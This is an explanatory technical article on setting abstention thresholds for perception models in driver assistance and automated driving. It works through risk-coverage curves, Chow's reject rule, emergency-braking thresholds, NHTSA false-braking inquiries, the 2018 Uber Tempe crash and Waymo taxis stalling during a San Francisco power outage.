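# Selective prediction in vehicle perception: setting abstention thresholds for a low tolerance of error

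## Coverage and error rate when perception may decline to answer

Selective prediction lets a machine-learning model withhold an answer that looks unreliable. It is also called selective classification, or classification with a reject option. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) traces the idea, now used with neural networks, to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970, the first of them on machine recognition of characters. Withholding unreliable answers reduces the number of wrong answers but also the number of answers overall, which is awkward in a vehicle because the car keeps moving when the model gives no answer.

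Perception is the part of a vehicle's software that turns camera, radar and laser measurements into a description of the road. A sign reader takes a patch of a camera image and returns a class, such as "speed limit 50". An object detector returns boxes, each with a class such as pedestrian or cyclist. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, which lets the software separate road from sidewalk. These outputs usually come with a confidence score, which should be higher for answers that are more likely to be right. The simplest way to make a model selective is to set a threshold on that score. The vehicle may use any answer that scores at or above the threshold, and the model abstains when the score is lower, leaving the vehicle without an answer from it for that input.

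What counts as one input depends on the model's output. It is one sign for a sign reader and one pixel for segmentation, so a segmentation model can answer on 95% of pixels and still abstain on every pixel of a distant pedestrian. An object detector gives no score to an object for which it proposes no box, so a count of right and wrong boxes omits that object. Most of what follows uses the sign reader because it is the simplest case.

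### Who is driving

When perception declines to answer, the consequence for the vehicle depends on who is responsible for driving. This is usually described using the levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, in standard J3016 from the engineering society SAE International. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout, reproduces the society's chart. Up to Level 2, the person in the driver's seat is driving whenever the automation features are on, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, but from Level 3 upwards that person is not driving while the features are on.

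Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance features, which the driver must supervise constantly, steering, braking or accelerating as needed (SAE Update, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation*, 2022). Level 0 features give only warnings and momentary help; the standard examples are automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning. The chart from SAE (2022) lists lane centring or adaptive cruise control for Level 1 and both at once for Level 2. For the higher levels, it lists a traffic jam chauffeur (Level 3), a local driverless taxi (Level 4) and a system that can drive everywhere in all conditions (Level 5). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) calls everything from Level 3 up an automated driving system, because it performs the complete driving task, including crash avoidance.

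Driver assistance is a far larger business than automated driving. Zhang (2026), in *UN adopts first global standard for automated driving as China expands role*, cites a Chinese ministry figure that 70% of this year's new passenger cars in China have combined driver assistance. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States had about 8,000 vehicles in total in 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The global rules, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, cover automated driving systems but not driver assistance. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they require such a system to match or exceed a competent human driver. When a sign reader abstains in an assistance function, a driver who is supposed to be watching the road can still read the sign, but an automated driving system needs its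 own way to handle the missing answer.

### A predictor and a rule for accepting its answers

El-Yaniv and Wiener define a selective classifier as a pair $(f, g)$, where $f$ is an ordinary classifier that would answer on every input and $g$ is a selection function that gives the probability that the system accepts $f(x)$ for each input $x$. Their general form allows a random choice, but practical systems almost always use a yes-or-no rule, with $g(x) = 1$ when the score reaches the threshold and $g(x) = 0$ otherwise. The two parts can be built separately. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) treat $f$ as a finished black box and work only on $g$. A carmaker is in the same position when it buys a perception module and can change little except what the car does with the module's output.

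Two numbers describe the pair. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the model answers:

$$\Phi(f,g) = \mathbb{E}[g(X)]$$

Selective risk is the average loss among the answers given:

$$R(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\, g(X)]}{\Phi(f,g)}$$

Here $X$ is an input, $Y$ is its true label, and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all inputs the system could meet. Developers cannot compute that average, so they estimate coverage and selective risk on labelled data. Estimated coverage is the fraction of inputs that the system accepts, and estimated selective risk is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong.

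Because risk is calculated by dividing by coverage, a risk figure is uninformative without the coverage figure. A rule that rejects everything never errs. El-Yaniv and Wiener asked how much coverage a learner can guarantee if it must make no errors. They proved that for linear classifiers it can guarantee none in general, because some input distributions force any such learner to reject everything, even when the labels contain no noise. That is the worst case, and a guarantee is possible for some other distributions, such as mixtures of bell-shaped ones. But their warning that very small risks may require very high rejection rates applies to anyone with a low tolerance of error.

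### One thousand sign readings

Suppose a developer runs a sign reader on 1,000 labelled images and sorts the readings into four bands by score. The figures are invented. In each row, the last two columns give the result if the system accepts that band and every band above it.

| Score | Readings | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 600 | 3 | 60% | 3/600 = 0.5% |
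| 0.95 to 0.99 | 200 | 5 | 80% | 8/800 = 1.0% |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 120 | 12 | 92% | 20/920 = 2.2% |
| below 0.80 | 80 | 30 | 100% | 50/1,000 = 5.0% |

Without a threshold, the sign reader misreads one sign in twenty. A threshold of 0.80 more than halves that rate, removing 30 wrong readings and only 50 correct ones. Raising the threshold to 0.95 removes another 12 wrong readings and 108 correct ones. Raising it again to 0.99 removes only 5 more wrong readings, along with 195 correct ones.

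The number of correct readings lost per avoided error therefore rises from under two to nine, and then to 39. A good score normally behaves this way, because the easy errors score lowest and each further cut removes mostly correct readings. Whether avoiding one misreading justifies losing 39 correct readings depends on what the vehicle does without them.

A developer can also start from the maximum error rate allowed for the function and use the table to find the threshold and coverage. For a risk tolerance of 1%, the threshold is 0.95 and the coverage is 80%. For 0.5%, the threshold is 0.99 and the coverage is 60%. None of the four thresholds meets a tolerance of 0.1%, and 600 readings would be too few to establish such a low rate anyway. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, reports coverage at a target risk as one of its two main measures of a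 score's quality.

### The curve and its ideal

The four rows of the table can be plotted as a risk-coverage curve, with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical one. (El-Yaniv and Wiener drew the axes the other way round, which matters when comparing figures between papers.) The curve gets steeper as coverage increases. Selective risk rises by 0.5 percentage points between 60% and 80% coverage, by 1.2 points between 80% and 92%, and by 2.8 points between 92% and 100%. The example has no points below 60% coverage because it does not break down the readings that score 0.99 or more. With the individual scores, the developer could move the threshold past one reading at a time and get a curve with up to a thousand points.

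Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, judge curves like this one by comparing them with the curve of a perfect ranking, in which every right answer scores above every wrong one. The invented reader gets 950 signs right. A perfect ranking would accept those 950 first, so its selective risk would be zero up to 95% coverage. Beyond that, only wrong answers remain to be accepted, so accuracy among the accepted answers is 0.95 divided by coverage. Selective risk is therefore 1.0% at 96% coverage, 3.1% at 98% and 5.0% at 100%.

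Both curves end at the same point, since reordering doesn't change the total number of errors. Rabanser and Papernot call the vertical distance between the curves the selective classification gap. For the sign reader, it is 0.5 points at 60% coverage, 1.0 at 80% and 2.2 at 92%. They bound the gap by a sum of terms for ambiguity in the inputs, limits of the model, errors in ranking, the finite sample, and leftovers such as changed conditions. The ambiguity term explains why the ideal is partly out of reach on a real road. A snow-covered sign may be unreadable to anyone, and no score computed without the true label could predict when a model will guess it correctly by luck.

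One consequence of the ranking term is that the curve depends only on the order of the scores. If the developer squeezes every score towards the middle, so that 0.99 becomes 0.90 and 0.95 becomes 0.85, the readings keep their order, and a threshold of 0.90 now accepts exactly what 0.99 accepted before. The new scores may be more accurate as probabilities, but the curve is unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot use this point to dispute the common belief that recalibrating a model's scores improves its abstentions. The usual kind of recalibration stretches or shrinks the scale and rarely changes the order.

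### What the area under the curve averages away

Researchers comparing many models usually summarize each one by the area under its risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) give the most useful interpretation of this area. It is the average of the selective risks at evenly spaced coverages, so it estimates the risk at a coverage picked at random.

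*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on checking scientific claims, calculates the area under a risk-coverage curve by joining neighbouring points with straight lines and adding up the strips beneath them. For the sign reader, this method gives 0.0063 between 60% and 100% coverage. Assuming selective risk stays at 0.5% below 60% coverage, that range adds 0.0030. The total is 0.0093, an average selective risk of 0.93%. A perfect ranking of the same readings would give 0.13%.

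However, the developer sets a vehicle's coverage by fixing a threshold, not at random, and for a function with a strict tolerance that threshold lies at the low-risk end of the curve. Almost a third of the area under the sign reader's curve comes from the last 8 points of coverage, where such a function would never operate. A second invented reader illustrates the problem. It makes half as many mistakes, 25 in 1,000, with 4, 3, 5 and 13 of them in the same four bands.

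| Coverage | First reader | Perfect ranking of the first reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| 92% | 2.2% | 0% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Average (area) | 0.93% | 0.13% | 0.84% |

The second reader is more accurate and has the smaller area, so a benchmark would rank it first on both counts. Yet for a tolerance of 0.5% the first reader can answer on 60% of signs, and the second has no usable threshold in the table. (Three errors against four in 600 readings could easily be chance. The comparison supposes that the rates hold up over far more data.)

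In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) tested label smoothing, a common training method that replaces the label "certainly this class" with "mostly this class, and a little of every other". They trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, and segmentation networks on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, varying only the amount of smoothing. The smoothed models had slightly lower error at high coverage but soon fell behind as coverage decreased. At a selective risk of 1% on ImageNet, their coverage was close to zero, so choosing between the models by accuracy would have favoured one that is useless at that tolerance. In one street scene, a smoothed network labelled part of a sidewalk as road with high confidence, while the network without smoothing made the same mistake but ranked it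 much lower in confidence. A single picture proves little, but the curves on both datasets are consistent with it.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to the area for what looks like the opposite reason. In their view it gives confident errors too much weight. The arithmetic bears them out. An error counts towards selective risk at every coverage from its own rank upwards, and near the top of the ranking there are few other answers to dilute it. Among 1,000 readings, an error on the highest-scoring one adds 0.75 percentage points to the average, an error at rank 500 adds 0.07, and an error at rank 950 adds about 0.005. (It also means that the flat 0.5% assumed above for the first 600 readings was doing a good deal of work.)

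They propose instead averaging the number of wrong accepted answers as a share of all inputs, including those on which the model abstained. The switch changed which three of 13 scoring methods ranked best on five of six datasets. The new measure may well be fairer for comparing methods in general. It is less clearly an improvement for vehicles, because it gives less weight to confident errors, which no reasonable threshold removes.

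Both complaints can be true, because a handful of top-ranked mistakes can change the area substantially even when it mostly measures performance at coverages that a given function will never use. Traub and colleagues keep ordinary selective risk for judging a system at a fixed threshold, and suggest averaging over part of the coverage range when some coverages are irrelevant. For a vehicle function with a stated error tolerance, coverage at that tolerance is a more direct measure.

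### When a stricter threshold raises the error rate

Raising the threshold reliably lowers selective risk only if the score ranks readings well. Selective risk before the increase is a weighted average of the error rates among the readings kept and the readings removed, so it falls exactly when the readings removed are wrong more often than those kept. In the original example, raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 removes readings with a 2.5% error rate and keeps readings with a 0.5% error rate, so selective risk falls.

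Some lorries carry round plates on the back that look like speed-limit signs, and the system reads them as signs with near certainty. In a variant of the example, these plates put 12 wrong readings in the top confidence band and leave 2 in the next. A threshold of 0.95 then gives 14 errors in 800 answers, or 1.75%, and a threshold of 0.99 gives 12 in 600, or 2.0%. The stricter threshold discards 198 correct answers and raises selective risk.

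The number of wrong answers fell from 14 to 12, and it can never rise, because a stricter threshold only removes answers. But the error rate among the remaining answers, the selective risk, went up. Whether the count or the rate matters more depends on the function. A requirement that limits selective risk to, say, 1.8% would be met here at a threshold of 0.95 but not at 0.99, which would confuse a team that expected a stricter threshold to lower the risk.

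Traub and colleagues show the same effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One of their scoring methods made 446 errors, and the four most confident errors produced four peaks in selective risk at coverages below about 27%. In that region, a stricter threshold could easily raise the error rate. They found that the images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. A peak at the low-risk end may therefore come from the test data, so it is worth checking the few images responsible before blaming the score.

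The networks of a few years ago often ranked their own errors poorly. Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, described networks that gave over-confident predictions in unfamiliar situations where they should have abstained. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, tested 84 ImageNet classifiers and found that 58 improved considerably with a different score computed from the same outputs, without retraining. Before the change, some of the more accurate classifiers were worse at ranking their own errors than less accurate ones. Afterwards, a classifier's accuracy almost entirely determined its area under the curve. This is encouraging, but the photographs came from one collection, and Rabanser and Papernot have since found that changed conditions create a separate gap.

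A team can test its own threshold for this fault with the labelled data it already has, by comparing the error rate of the readings that a stricter setting would discard with that of the readings it would keep. If the discarded readings are no worse, the extra abstentions do not reduce selective risk, and the team needs a better confidence score.

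## What errors and abstentions cost in different driving functions

A stricter threshold discards some correct readings, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad an abstention is compared with an error. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and his 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, describes the best rule for rejecting.

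### Chow's rule

Let an error cost 1, an abstention cost $d$ and a correct answer nothing. If the answer to an input $x$ has probability $r(x)$ of being wrong, the average cost of giving it is

$$1 \cdot r(x) + 0 \cdot (1 - r(x)) = r(x)$$

Abstaining incurs a loss of $d$ whatever the truth is. The model should therefore answer when the expected loss from answering, $r(x)$, is less than $d$, and abstain when it is greater. Either choice is equally good when $r(x) = d$. Because this rule picks the option with the lower expected loss for every input, no other rule can have a lower average loss.

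The developer only needs to know whether $r(x)$ lies above or below $d$, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example in which an abstention costs 0.2. The model should answer whenever one class has a probability above 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Some newer methods amount to the same rule in another form. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) reports that, for any abstention cost, a threshold on a ratio of two probability densities can reproduce Chow's decisions.

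In the invented sign reader's four bands, from the highest scores down, 0.5%, 2.5%, 10% and 37.5% of readings are wrong. If an abstention costs a fifth of an error ($d$ = 20%), only the lowest band is bad enough to reject, so the threshold is 0.80. At $d$ = 5%, the reader should also reject the band with 10% errors, which puts the threshold at 0.95. At $d$ = 1%, only the top band is good enough, and the threshold is 0.99. Adding up the costs over all 1,000 readings confirms these choices:

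| Threshold | Errors | Abstentions | Total cost, $d$ = 20% | Total cost, $d$ = 5% | Total cost, $d$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 80 | 36 | 24 | 20.8 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 200 | 48 | 18 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 400 | 83 | 23 | 7 |

Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 prevents 5 errors but adds 200 abstentions, so it is worthwhile only if an abstention is less than a fortieth as harmful as an error. At $d$ = 20%, the strictest threshold is worse than no threshold.

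Both $d$ and a risk tolerance are percentages, but $d$ limits the error rate of the worst answers that the system still accepts, while a risk tolerance limits the average error rate over all accepted answers. With a risk tolerance of 5%, the sign reader could answer on every sign, including those in the band where it is wrong more than a third of the time. With $d$ = 5%, it abstains on a fifth of the signs and has a selective risk of 1%.

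In all three cases the threshold equals $1 - d$ because the invented scores are roughly accurate as probabilities. For instance, readings that score between 0.95 and 0.99 are right 97.5% of the time. This would not hold if the scores were compressed towards the middle. If 0.99 became 0.90, a developer who computed a threshold of 0.95 from $d$ = 5% may reject every reading. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Developers can avoid the worst of the problem by comparing $d$ with the error rate measured in each score band of labelled data.

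### Fixing a risk limit instead of a cost

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) argue in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that people often cannot put meaningful numbers on the costs of errors and abstentions, and give disengaging an autopilot as an example. An error there might kill someone, while an abstention might only annoy the driver or might hand control to a driver who isn't ready. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* points out that the two costs may not share a unit. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead set a limit on selective risk and maximize coverage within it.

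Setting a risk limit is more practical than choosing a cost for abstaining, but it still implies a range for that cost, $d$. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that a cost for abstaining, a limit on selective risk and a minimum coverage all lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts an answer when its probability of error is below some cut-off. For the sign reader, a risk limit of 1% gives a threshold of 0.95, which is also the right threshold for any $d$ between 2.5% and 10%. A team that picks 1% has in effect decided that an abstention costs between 2.5% and 10% as much as an error. If it picks 0.5%, the range is 0.5% to 2.5%.

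This conversion seems worth doing before approving a limit. An engineer who couldn't have supplied the right ratio may still see that the implied one is absurd. The conversion also brings back into the discussion what happens after the model abstains, which selective risk leaves out.

### Default actions

A moving car cannot do nothing. Every abstention turns into a default action, and the cost $d$ is really the cost of that action in the situation where the car takes it. Typical examples differ a good deal:

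| Function | Default action when perception abstains | Main harm from the default |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit display | Keep the last known limit or show none | The driver misses a change of limit |
| Automatic emergency braking | Do not brake | A missed detection |
| Motorway driving at Level 3 | Ask the driver to take over | The driver is not ready |
| Driverless taxi | Slow down, stop or ask a remote helper | A blocked lane or a collision from behind |

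A lower tolerance for collisions can move thresholds in opposite directions. To reduce collisions, a taxi should be surer that the road ahead is clear before it proceeds, so the threshold for the answer "clear" goes up. In emergency braking, the threshold for "pedestrian ahead" has to go down, because the car ignores everything below it. Reducing false activations requires raising that same braking threshold. An instruction to use a stricter threshold is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the answer, the default action and the harm to be reduced.

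For a sign, waiting is often a reasonable default because the next image will be larger and clearer. *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Kamale and colleagues, 2023) simulated a car's approach to ten types of sign from a German benchmark by making the images sharper and less noisy over six intervals. It assigned each kind of misreading a cost in euros, based on estimated costs of traffic violations such as fines and vehicle damage. For each possible label, the method calculates the average cost in the worst tenth of outcomes if the car acted on it, then selects the label with the lowest average. It lets the car act only when a running average of the cost falls below a limit, €10,000 in the paper's examples.

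With poor images, the method often selected the construction sign because the action for that sign was to drive slowly and carefully. For a sign with a high penalty for misreading, it waited until the last interval to decide. A higher limit let the car decide earlier. In a separate comparison without the waiting rule, the lowest-risk label led to the correct driving action nearly 20% more often than the most probable label did. This figure may not hold on a road, because the test used clean sign images with artificial blur and noise, and the advantage depends on the penalties assigned to each error. The approach does show that a system can be uncertain about a sign and still choose a suitable action.

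### When the expected harm justifies braking

Emergency braking needs a different calculation from Chow's, because the cost of abstaining depends on whether the hazard is real. Let $p$ be the probability that it is, $G$ the harm of a false activation, and $M$ the harm of a missed detection that braking would have prevented. Braking has an expected harm of $(1-p)G$, and not braking has an expected harm of $pM$. The car should brake when

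$$(1-p)\,G < p\,M, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{G}{G+M}$$

If a missed detection is 50 times as harmful as a false activation, the threshold for braking is a hazard probability of 1/51, or about 2%. In situations right at that threshold, the car would brake unnecessarily about 50 times for every real hazard.

However, the calculation assumes that nobody else will brake. In a car with a driver, many hazards that the software misses don't lead to a collision because the driver is watching. If drivers would prevent the collision in 90% of the missed cases, the expected harm of a miss drops to a tenth, $M/G$ falls from 50 to 5, and the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%. The table gives the threshold for other assumptions.

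| $M/G$ | No driver | Driver averts 50% | Driver averts 90% | Driver averts 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 50 | 2% | 4% | 17% | 67% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2% | 17% |

Having a good driver thus changes the threshold as much as a tenfold or hundredfold change in the harm ratio would. Copying a threshold from a driver assistance system into a driverless car would be a serious mistake, even with identical cameras and software. The table also assumes that $G$ is the same with and without a driver. This is only approximately true, because a driver can cancel some false activations by pressing the accelerator. $G$ should also include the long-term harm if annoyed drivers switch the function off.

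### False braking in the field

Driver complaints give some idea of how large $G$ is. American drivers can report false activations to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA may open a preliminary evaluation and then an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can demand a recall (Carrier Management, 2024).

In June 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year inquiry into "phantom braking" in 695,000 Tesla cars. According to its report, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the cars slowed while cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was engaged. The agency treated emergency braking as a separate system. A car typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override it. The agency counted about 25,900 incidents, nearly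 all from Tesla's records, and identified no collisions. It closed the case because it saw little demonstrated hazard, but added that this was not a finding that no defect exists.

In April 2024 NHTSA upgraded an inquiry into emergency braking that covers about 3 million Honda CR-V and Accord vehicles. Carrier Management reports 2,876 complaints in total, while NHTSA's opening document lists 1,294 from consumers, so the larger figure presumably includes reports made to Honda. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes a second Honda inquiry, which covers an estimated 295,125 Insight and Passport vehicles. In both cases Honda replied that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits. But many of the customers who complained said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. Both accounts could be true if the system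 was working as designed, with a low threshold for braking.

Drivers of Freightliner Cascadia heavy trucks told NHTSA that their trucks had braked with no obstacle ahead. The braking ranged from a brief touch to a full stop in the travel lane. By the time NHTSA began an engineering analysis of Freightliner and Western Star trucks, it had 347 reports, including 13 incidents with injuries and one with a death. The inquiry was still under way in April 2026, when the agency asked the manufacturer for more data in *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026).

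| Inquiry | Reports | Reports with a crash | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y (not emergency braking) | about 25,900 | 0 | 0% |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 475 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 2,876 | 47 | 1.6% |
| Freightliner and Western Star trucks | 347 | 24 | 6.9% |

These shares don't measure the probability that a false activation ends in a crash, because people are more likely to report a crash than a fright. The Tesla count also draws on much fuller company records. Still, the spread suggests that $G$ varies a lot between functions and vehicles. A truck that stops abruptly on a fast road is more dangerous than a car that slows by 15 mph before its driver presses the accelerator, so the truck's braking threshold should be higher if the other quantities are equal.

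Some false braking has little to do with thresholds. In November 2026 Paccar recalled more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks because their radar could register slow or stationary objects in the left lane as vehicles in the truck's path. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* reports that the software failed to save its settings and reverted to a default that put the radar too far to the left. The radar detected real objects but put them in the wrong place, so a higher threshold would probably not have helped much. Paccar estimated that 0.1% of the trucks had the fault. It had received eight reports and knew of no injuries.

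### What falling complaint counts leave unknown

Reports of sudden slowing in the Tesla inquiry fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA notes that Tesla issued two software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022. It also notes that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the inquiry and press coverage, so part of the rise and fall may reflect publicity. Even if the whole decline is real, complaint counts cannot show whether the software became better at distinguishing hazards from shadows or just less likely to brake.

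In an invented example, an emergency-braking system scores 400 situations between 2% and 17% over some long distance, and 24 of them are real hazards. Raising the threshold from 2% to 17% removes 376 false activations and 24 justified ones. With $M/G$ = 50, this prevents 376 units of harm and adds 1,200 if no driver is watching. If drivers avert 90% of the missed cases, it adds only 120, so the change is worth making. Complaints about false braking would fall by the same amount in both cases.

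Drivers rarely complain about missed detections. A driver notices almost every false activation, but when the system fails to react to a real hazard, the driver usually brakes and may never learn that the software missed it. If there is a crash, it can look like ordinary human error. Evidence about missed braking therefore tends to come from other sources. NHTSA's *Emergency Braking System May Not Engage* (2022) acknowledges a recall of 17 Freightliner trucks. The Brake Report's *Freightliner Recalls Certain Trucks for AEB Issue* traces that recall to the manufacturer's own engineers, who theorized in 2021 that two independent failures at once could weaken the braking.

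Another Tesla inquiry concerns a system that may have kept operating beyond its limits. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) describes an alleged failure of Full Self-Driving to detect when poor visibility has degraded its perception and to warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 based on incident reports filed under a standing federal order, not drivers' complaints, and moved to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles in March 2026. A regulator that looked only at phantom-braking complaints could miss this kind of fault. To judge a braking threshold, a developer needs to count missed hazards separately, for example by replaying recorded drives in which people have marked every hazard.

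### Action suppression in the 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct what the software had done.

The software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict where she was going. It did not place her fully in the car's path and register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

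The software then held back braking for one second, or until the operator took control, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. The software did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber told the investigators that it had introduced the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After the second, the software could use the hardest permitted braking only if that would still prevent the collision. It wouldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. It hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

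Action suppression was a time-limited abstention during which the system did not brake by default. This made sense only if the operator would prevent nearly all the crashes that the system missed. But the operator had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

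Prompt braking could not have stopped the car in time at that stage. Based on the speeds in the investigators' timeline, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the emergency began. With the maximum braking Uber allowed and the faster build-up it adopted later, the car would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 23 mph instead of 39. This is a rough estimate, but such a difference matters a great deal for a pedestrian's safety.

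Uber later removed action suppression in stages and let the car brake hard even when this would only make a crash less severe. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. It had previously tested at up to 45 mph, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at those speeds. Uber had also improved the perception software. In its own simulation of the crash, the newer version recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it, early enough to avoid hitting her. Recognizing her sooner seems to have helped more than the braking changes, because it avoided the difficult choice about late braking.

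### Handing over to a driver

Geifman and El-Yaniv imagined a driving network that detects when it cannot handle a situation, disengages in advance and alerts the human driver. Advance warning matters because the driver may be asleep. Uber's test system sounded an early alert when the car was about to leave its mapped area. If the operator did not respond, the system sounded another alert and began to slow the car. After a sudden sensor or software fault, it alerted the operator only as it disengaged.

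A handover works only if the driver has time to respond. Suppose a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and act. At 120 km/h the car covers about 167 metres in that time. If perception abstains on an object 80 metres ahead, the car reaches it in 2.4 seconds, so asking the driver for help is not a workable default action. Handover suits problems that develop slowly, such as thickening fog or the approaching end of the operational design domain. For a single doubtful object at close range, the car has to decide by itself whether to brake.

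The driver's attention also varies. Uber required its operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, but the operator in Tempe looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash, and once, earlier in the trip, for 26.5 seconds. One badly distracted operator can't represent drivers in general, but unlike most car owners, she was trained and paid for the task. After the crash, Uber put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and added a camera system that chimes when the person in that seat looks away for several seconds.

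The braking threshold should be lower for a less attentive driver. If a driver averts 90% of missed cases when watching and 20% otherwise, and watches two thirds of the time, the driver averts 67% overall. With $M/G$ = 50, the threshold is then about 6%, compared with 17% for a driver who always watches. A car with a camera on the driver could in principle lower the threshold whenever the driver looks away.

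Warnings involve the same trade-off as braking, but with less potential harm. The attentive driver in the earlier example averts 90% of missed cases unaided, which leaves an expected harm of $5G$ when a hazard is real. If a warning would prevent half of that, and a false warning does a tenth as much harm as a false activation, the car should warn when $p$ exceeds $0.1/(0.1+2.5)$, or about 4%, well before it brakes. But at this threshold about 25 warnings are false for each real one, and people learn to ignore a device that is usually wrong. If false warnings make the driver so unresponsive that each warning prevents only a tenth of the remaining harm, the threshold for warning rises to 17%, the same as for braking. The benefit of a warning depends on how many false ones came before it, and a developer has to measure that with real drivers over weeks.

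### Stopping in traffic and asking for remote help

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over. Under an Arizona order of March 2018, companies testing cars with no person inside had to state that the cars could reach a "minimal risk condition" after a failure, which the NTSB explains is a reasonably safe state such as a complete stop. Stopping on a hard shoulder may be reasonably safe, but the Freightliner drivers complained about complete stops in a travel lane. Land Line reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University found driverless cars stopping abruptly for no reason. The harm from stopping therefore depends on where the car is, which is one reason to plan ahead so that a safe fallback manoeuvre is always available.

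Remote help is meant to shorten these stops. The car sends a description of its situation, a person confirms or corrects its interpretation, and the car drives on. This works well when requests are rare and spread out. On 20 December 2025, a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis needed help at the same time. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

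According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check. During a power outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. The outage caused a spike in requests and then a backlog, and some of the resulting delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo paused the service and had its cars pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves.

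A confirmation request counts as an abstention if the car will not act on its own reading of the junction until somebody replies. That seems to be what happened, but Waymo does not explain in its account what triggers a request, or give the number of requests or the waiting times. Many vehicles may therefore have abstained at once, but much of this is inference.

An invented example shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. A fleet has 1,000 taxis and five remote helpers, and each request takes 30 seconds. On a normal day each taxi asks for help once every ten hours, so the fleet makes 100 requests an hour, which keeps less than one helper busy. During a power cut each taxi meets a dark traffic signal every three minutes. Even if it handles nine out of ten by itself and asks for help with the rest, the fleet makes 2,000 requests an hour, and five helpers can handle only 600.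 The queue grows by more than 20 taxis a minute at first, then more slowly as fewer taxis are left to make requests.

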